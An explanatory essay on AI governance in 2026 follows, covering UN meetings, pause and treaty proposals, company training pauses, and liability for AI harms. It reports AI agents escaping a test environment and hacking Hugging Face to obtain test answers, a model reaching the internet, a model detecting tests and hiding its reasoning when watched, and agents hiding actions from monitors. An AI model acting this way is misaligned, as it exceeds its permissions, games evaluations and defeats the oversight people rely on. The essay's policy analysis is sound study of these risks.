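The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state. In 2004, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. In principle, it could order them to control dangerous AI models in the same way. But the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not act against the countries where most frontier developers work.

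Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that at the meeting on 23 September, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. The meeting was a briefing, not a negotiation, but the invited experts made fairly specific requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to warn one another of new threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

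Amodei's example is a sensible place to start, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states from developing biological weapons by any method. A new ban would add the most if it also required states to control what their companies release, which would be much harder to agree on.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of the July attack, instead warned the Council that the greater danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between strong countries and the rest. If he is right, an institution that restricts access to the best models could make most countries less safe.

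The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate that Latvia convened on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador focused on the use of AI in war and by terrorists. Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and for ways to hold their makers to account, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants already are.

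### The Bridgetown framework

The day before that debate, the UN and Barbados had held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres used it to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would contain:

- safety measures that countries have in common
- similar approaches to testing
- clear standards and safeguards
- minimum requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
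- help for countries that cannot do these things alone.

Arab News reports that Guterres wants states to develop the framework "within the next year", which would mean by about November 2027. His term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to press them.

Before the summit, Gill was careful to limit expectations, describing a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Guterres likewise said he did not want one model for every country. He wanted countries to use comparable tests and the same terms, and to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

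A voluntary framework could still have practical effects. If it included a recognised test for whether a model gives safe medical advice in a range of languages, Barbados could require any model it bought for its hospitals to pass, without having to design the test itself. Mottley wanted her kill switch to be a similar condition of sale. If enough countries wrote the same condition into their contracts, developers would have a commercial reason to meet it.

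The proposal for independent oversight is harder to reconcile with Gill's description. An overseer needs access to the model, and a developer can refuse access unless a law requires it. The EU has such a law, but most countries at Bridgetown do not. The framework would therefore depend on national laws or on developers granting access voluntarily.

The hosts also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for neighbouring countries to share. Guterres has proposed a fund for the same purpose, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the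 declaration names no donors and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### The American objection

The United States has opposed the UN's role more openly than any other country. Before the February vote on the Panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the UN had chosen the Panel's members without transparency. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, proposed to the Security Council that governments instead develop their own expertise and institutions and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices.

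This objection to the Panel is weak. The Panel has no authority over AI, and Chinese and Russian members hold only three of its 40 seats. The complaint about transparency is fairer, because the bodies that reviewed the candidates all belong to the UN system.

The objection is stronger against what the UN might build later. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once enough countries write it into their laws or contracts, and American companies would then have to follow rules that Congress never passed. Governments that censor their own citizens would have helped write those rules, with an equal vote in the Assembly. One country might use a standard against "harmful" content to protect children, for example, while another used it to silence critics.

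The United States could reduce this danger by taking part in the drafting, as it did with its own resolution in March 2024. If it stays away, it will have less influence over standards that its companies may have to meet abroad. Other countries can write testing standards without American help and enforce them in their own markets, but they could not inspect American developers without American consent. The objection is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a body like the IAEA than to testing standards.

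### The vote of November 2026

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's central role in international discussion of non-military AI and supports the Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also opposes a monopoly on AI by a few companies and states.

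Many countries that opposed the draft support the UN's work on AI. Norway voted against it two months after helping to write the Call for Control. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote of 79 to 57 is therefore a poor measure of how many countries oppose international AI governance or support strict safety rules.

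Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports that Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov accused Western countries of trying to delay important decisions. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) recounts that Russia had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus and that each state should decide its own controls. Russia's draft then ended a run of consensus texts on AI in the General Assembly, and the draft lends some support to the American worry about who would shape UN rules.

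The Russian press reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47. The higher figure is slightly more plausible because it would bring the total to 183 votes, close to the 184 and 183 that EconoTimes gives for two other drafts the committee approved. But the article also gives 47 abstentions for one of those drafts, on trade, and someone may have copied the number from one vote to the other. The committee's approval was not final, and the full General Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December, although Vedomosti reported in its headline that the Assembly had already adopted it.

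Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

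## The case for slowing or halting development

The framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown would have countries test advanced models in similar ways, and the EU AI Act already requires developers to test theirs. Neither limits how capable a model may become. People who want to slow or halt AI development think such a limit is necessary, because a test can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe.

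Their argument has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than research on making AI systems safe.
2. If a highly capable system goes wrong, the damage may be irreversible.
3. Safety research could catch up if it had more time, and only a limit on development would provide that time.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) support the first premise by pointing to easier problems that developers have tried and failed to solve. Models still give in to jailbreaks, cheat on tasks and lie to users. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

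The best reason to doubt the first premise is that AI can also speed up safety research, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for failures that benchmarks already measured. But developers can probably measure a model's skill at coding or mathematics more easily than its honesty.

The second premise is that people might get only one attempt at building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. If a superintelligence took control and resisted correction, they might be unable to fix the mistake and try again. Aviation, by contrast, became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could then redesign the aircraft.

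The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this premise. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as arguing that intelligence can't be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, one will eventually surpass people. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect slower progress in fields such as biology, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, since human scientists need experiments too.

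The case for slowing or halting AI development doesn't require certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that other industries guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. The experts' estimates are opinions, with no record of past cases to support them. But even someone who puts the chance at 1% has to explain why that would be acceptable.

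Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Amodei accepts much of the first two, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that companies can build AI safely if they slow down, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The Trump administration also expects rivals to keep developing AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, distrusts the officials who would enforce a limit. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the regulators.

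### A treaty against superintelligence

Three different proposals are often called a pause. The strictest is a prohibition on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for in October 2025. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

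MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues wrote, describes how such a prohibition could work. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The main provisions of the MIRI draft are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.
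- Member states locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility.
- Members restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- The United States and China lead an executive council, which other powerful states may join.
- Members control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and can use sanctions against countries that stay out. As a last resort they can disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

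The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties start. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train either again, though people could keep using existing models.

Some arithmetic shows how the limits on chips and training fit together. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would therefore perform about 2 × 10^23 in a year:

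16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

At that rate a hidden cluster would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to start, in about 18 days. The limit on chips would therefore do much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the monitoring rule.

The ban restricts research because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same 10^24 FLOP. Without these restrictions, the ban would gradually stop working. The restrictions are also probably the hardest part of the ban to defend in a free society, since a government would be telling scientists which ideas they may not pursue.

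Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think that it would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, but that the political will did not exist.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A US law can't bind Chinese developers, so on its own the bill would amount to a unilateral pause.

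### Coordinated pacing

The second proposal is to slow development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which made the statement easier to sign. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* criticises this restraint, arguing that people should stop the attempt to replace human workers instead of building a pause button they might never press. Mark Zuckerberg had the opposite objection,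 calling rival laboratories' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
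2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition between them makes this legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but wouldn't help much against a model that escapes during training.

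Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law based on the plan. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to independent tests, admit embedded evaluators and meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and the government could block an unsafe model. To limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could extend the wait.

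Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its models after six more generations, and works out what the waits would add:

6 × 14 days = 84 days

Assuming six generations, which is only Häggström's guess, the waiting periods Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own version would add far less. Both totals are probably too high, because people and older models would continue capabilities research during each wait.

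Critics also doubt that officials could use the proposed safety thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Reviewing models one by one might then give dangerous development official approval. This is a serious problem for the thresholds, but less so for the waiting period, which a company must observe whatever the tests find.

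Embedded evaluation has at least begun. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have been working with Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that companies are holding back some access to protect their intellectual property.

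### A pause after a failed test

The third proposal lets developers continue until a test shows that a model is dangerous. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett described a version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. They study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

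Anthropic's old pledge committed only Anthropic to a conditional pause. Under a coordinated pause, a failed test would also stop the company's rivals, so a careful developer wouldn't fall behind by reporting the failure. It would still lose time and sales, so it might prefer a test that its model is likely to pass. An independent tester would reduce that temptation.

A test with no clear result is a harder problem. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it detected that it was in a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

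A conditional pause would not have stopped that release unless its rules counted an inconclusive test as a failure. A prohibition like MIRI's would forbid development until someone can show that it is safe. Because the evidence is often poor at present, the choice between the two proposals depends a good deal on who should have to prove their case.

### If alignment were solved

Some advocates of a halt think that even a complete solution to alignment would not be enough. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that one company's aligned AI doesn't stop another company, or a criminal, from building an unaligned one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer was a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence makes it impossible for anyone else to build dangerous AI, for example by melting the world's AI chips. The leading laboratories don't seem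 to be planning one, so the paper argues that governments would have to keep powerful AI away from unsafe developers. But if governments can keep it from almost everyone, they can also keep it from the leading laboratories, and then nobody needs to solve alignment to prevent a takeover.

A commenter objected that an aligned AI could help detect and stop dangerous ones. The author replied that it could do so in two ways. It could prevent people from building dangerous AIs, but only a state could lawfully do that, so this would still be regulation, with AI as a tool. Or it could defend against dangerous AIs that already existed, which would work only if defence turned out to be easier than attack.

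The first half of the argument is convincing, but the second half needs more support, because stopping a small group from obtaining advanced AI is politically much easier than stopping the companies and governments that already have it. The nuclear powers have done far more to prevent other countries from building bombs than to give up their own. If governments exempt a few leading laboratories, as seems likely, public safety will still depend on whether those laboratories can align their models.

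### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work in 2026. Besides Anthropic's shorter pause in the summer, there were three main cases:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
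| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | To improve security and alignment, with no incident as the trigger |

OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

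The second pause is the best evidence of what a company can do with extra time. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so the repair probably benefited people outside the company too.

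Nobody outside OpenAI decided whether it had done enough to resume training, though. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

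Anthropic's delay was longer, and it was more unusual because the company hadn't just suffered an incident. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

These cases disprove the claim that a company at the frontier can never pause. They are weaker evidence that a pause could last long enough to solve alignment. Engineers already know how to find and repair faults in software, and eleven days was enough to do it. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligent system reliably honest, and no company has held back for more than a few months. Rodriguez also points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements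 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Objections to a pause

The most common objection is that a pause helps whoever doesn't join it. Scher and colleagues agree that this is true of a unilateral pause. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and they want every country to stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement with China while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter adds that China has a stronger incentive to pause because it is behind.

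Neither government has shown much interest in such an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips away from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That may protect the American lead while companies slow down, but it makes the plan harder to present to China as a fair exchange. Verifying a deal would be a separate problem.

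Some people think a company should stop even if its rivals won't. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay it. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but disagrees that a company should stop alone, and Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, in which case survival may depend on having people who care about alignment inside the leading companies, because if they all quit, the least careful people will build the technology. Mowshowitz replies that resignations work when the people who leave also raise the alarm. Whether they should stay depends largely on how likely those companies are to succeed at alignment. Leaving could waste a reasonable chance of success, but if there is almost none, staying mostly speeds up the race.

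Another objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause. Suppose the largest possible training run grows fourfold each year, and governments ban large runs for two years while chipmakers keep producing chips. The first run afterwards could be 16 times larger than the last one before the ban, and researchers would have missed the chance to study the models in between. Governments could avoid most of this jump by raising the limit gradually. The Astral Codex Ten dialogue proposes a similar approach, with agreed "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that developers must reach before moving on. But MIRI's draft treaty would track new chips instead of ending their production. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, its members could have far more computing power than they started with, and a strong incentive to use it quickly.

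A third objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Amodei thinks this was a good argument against a pause in 2023, when models could not yet act or deceive coherently enough to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he says, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would have plenty to do if progress slowed.

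His reply works better for a pause of a year or two than for one of several decades. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more advanced systems. If they are right, researchers limited to today's models might never encounter those problems and could not be confident they had solved them. Allowing slightly more capable models every few years would let researchers find new problems gradually, but each increase would bring back some of the risk the halt was meant to prevent.

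## The case that the problem is corporate and state power

Most people who want to slow or halt AI development hope to give researchers time to make models do what their developers intend. Other critics worry more about what developers and their customers want to use the models for. A perfectly aligned surveillance system could still help a government track its opponents.

These critics think that treating AI safety as a problem of model behaviour leaves out two political questions: who decides what AI is for, and who answers for the harm it does.

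### Who chooses the values?

In 2023 Aaron Snoswell, an Australian AI researcher, argued in The Conversation that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place". Engineers can specify a model's values directly or have it infer them from data about people. Either way, someone has to decide which values count when people disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's secrets from her parents. Snoswell wants public debate and democratic institutions to decide, and he is wary of companies that merely consult more of their users. A company that runs the consultation still picks the questions and can ignore the answers.

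He also complained that alignment researchers concentrated on hypothetical future systems and neglected present harms, such as exploitative working conditions. The complaint about hypothetical systems is much less convincing now that agents have broken into other companies' servers. His argument about power holds up better, since developers still write most of the rules their models learn to follow.

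Lazar and Nelson made a related case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current products. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats safety as a result of the technology and of the people and institutions around it. If a welfare office uses an algorithm to detect fraud, an engineer might measure how often it is wrong. Someone taking a sociotechnical approach would also ask whether a caseworker can overrule it and whether a person it wrongly flags can appeal.

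Data & Society's reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) includes an argument by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf that our failure to prevent present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, leaves us ill-prepared to control larger ones. That is a good reason to build institutions now, but experience with present harms will only partly carry over, because a regulator who can detect biased hiring software won't necessarily know how to contain an AI agent.

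Democratic control also has difficulties. A model may have users in nearly every country, and no parliament represents them all. A majority can also choose values that harm a minority. And if a parliament decides that models must not help track dissidents, engineers still have to make the models refuse.

### Enforcing the laws that exist

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments should start by enforcing the laws they already have. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the aim of the Call for Control but criticised its remedy, according to cash.ch. He said politicians were overlooking that it was companies they were losing control of. A global agreement, he argued, would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. The EU and the United States could instead enforce European law and the laws against hacking immediately. He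 thought the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

A week before the Call, Spielkamp (2026) asked in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* why nobody at OpenAI seemed to risk prison for the hack of Hugging Face, when American governments had threatened activists with long sentences under similar laws. He quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who points out that people grant an agent the computing power, money and access rights it needs. In her view, an agent with wide powers and no supervision is a failure of corporate management.

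But a prosecution would be difficult. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks in without human direction, according to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026). In Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That would be hard to show because OpenAI's developers had not anticipated the escape.

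The AI Act already allows fines close to what Spielkamp wants, so he is right that governments could use existing law sooner than they could agree on a treaty. His threat of prison is much weaker, at least until a developer lets the same thing happen again.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, similarly warned that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on as usual without facing real liability.

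### Who would pay for the Hugging Face hack?

A civil claim has better prospects, because the standard of proof is lower. Weil works through the legal problems in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the solutions to the test.

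If an employee had done this for OpenAI, the company would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed the employee carefully. US law does not treat an AI agent as an employee or a legal person, so a victim would probably have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

The victim would first have to show fault, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would. Weil thinks the best argument is that OpenAI relaxed the safeguards, but testers have a good reason to relax them when they want to know the worst a model can do. Developers have no settled standard of care for containing such a model, and OpenAI holds the relevant evidence.

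The victim would also have to show causation, meaning that the damage would not have happened without the carelessness. OpenAI could argue that its models would have escaped even with their usual safeguards on, and the victim would need access to the models to test this. Several companies may share the blame. After one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm running its cybersecurity evaluations, had given the model internet access by mistake. A victim could sue both Meta and Irregular, and they could then sue each other.

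Weil proposes that courts treat frontier developers like keepers of wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim has to prove that the agent caused the damage but not that the developer was careless. Developers would have a reason to consider every useful precaution, including ones that no court would have thought to require. The rule would also make dangerous tests more expensive, though a company that skipped them would risk paying for a worse accident after release.

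Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected damage = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected cost to the company = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The company has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on preventing the accident, although prevention is worth ten times as much to everyone else. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because the developer would pay for some of the risk in advance and an insurer could charge less for better safeguards. But insurers have few past claims to set prices from. They also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so they would have to decide whether an agent's deliberate attack falls under that exclusion. And they couldn't cover a trillion-dollar loss. The United States requires nuclear power operators to carry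 insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and caps what they must pay.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, but LASST, a public-interest law group, sued the company in a California court on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. If the court ordered OpenAI to prevent another attack, a judge would in effect be regulating the company and might have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

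In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove causation in such claims. If a victim proved that a developer was at fault and showed that the fault had probably influenced what the system did, a court could have presumed the causal link unless the developer disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* dates the decision to immediately after the Paris summit, where the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape.

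A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

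### Small states at risk

A Barbadian bank hacked by an American developer's agent would face all these problems and more. It would have to sue in the United States, or win in Barbados and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

Mottley wants developers to pay for such damage and wants her kill switch written into contracts of sale. Those contracts could also require the developer to carry insurance and accept the authority of Barbadian courts. This would help with a faulty model in a Barbadian hospital. It would do little about an agent attacking from abroad, because the agent could attack Barbados even if its developer has no customers there.

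Mottley complains more broadly that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, Noroeste reports from the Bridgetown summit. Guterres told her there that power used to shift between countries but was now moving from states to a few companies and individuals. He thought the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were badly equipped for this.

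Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. A small state can address those risks itself but has much less influence over what happens inside a laboratory in California.

### Gradual disempowerment

Concern about power can seem separate from the fear that humanity will lose control of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, connect the two. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system malfunctions or tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

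1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI can pursue the reward more effectively.
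5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would protect them.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The second step is easiest to see in a state. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, rulers would have one less reason to listen to their citizens.

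About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, that income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it.

Each decision along the way could be sensible for whoever made it. A firm replaces its accountants because its rivals have replaced theirs, and a ministry automates its paperwork to save money. The AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Better alignment might even speed up the process, since people will delegate more to a system they trust.

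People might also notice the problem too late. In a simplified economic model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would give workers little reason to object while they still had the most power to do so. A basic income would replace the lost wages, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring people to make critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it could fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

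The argument is plausible but speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed most people, the argument would hold only up to about the third step. The comparison with oil states is also not decisive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may be able to keep them. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, whereas the argument concerns a future in which AI does most of it.

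Another objection is that people could live on shares in AI companies and keep their influence as owners. Kulveit and colleagues respond that England's landowners began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### When a system defies its owner

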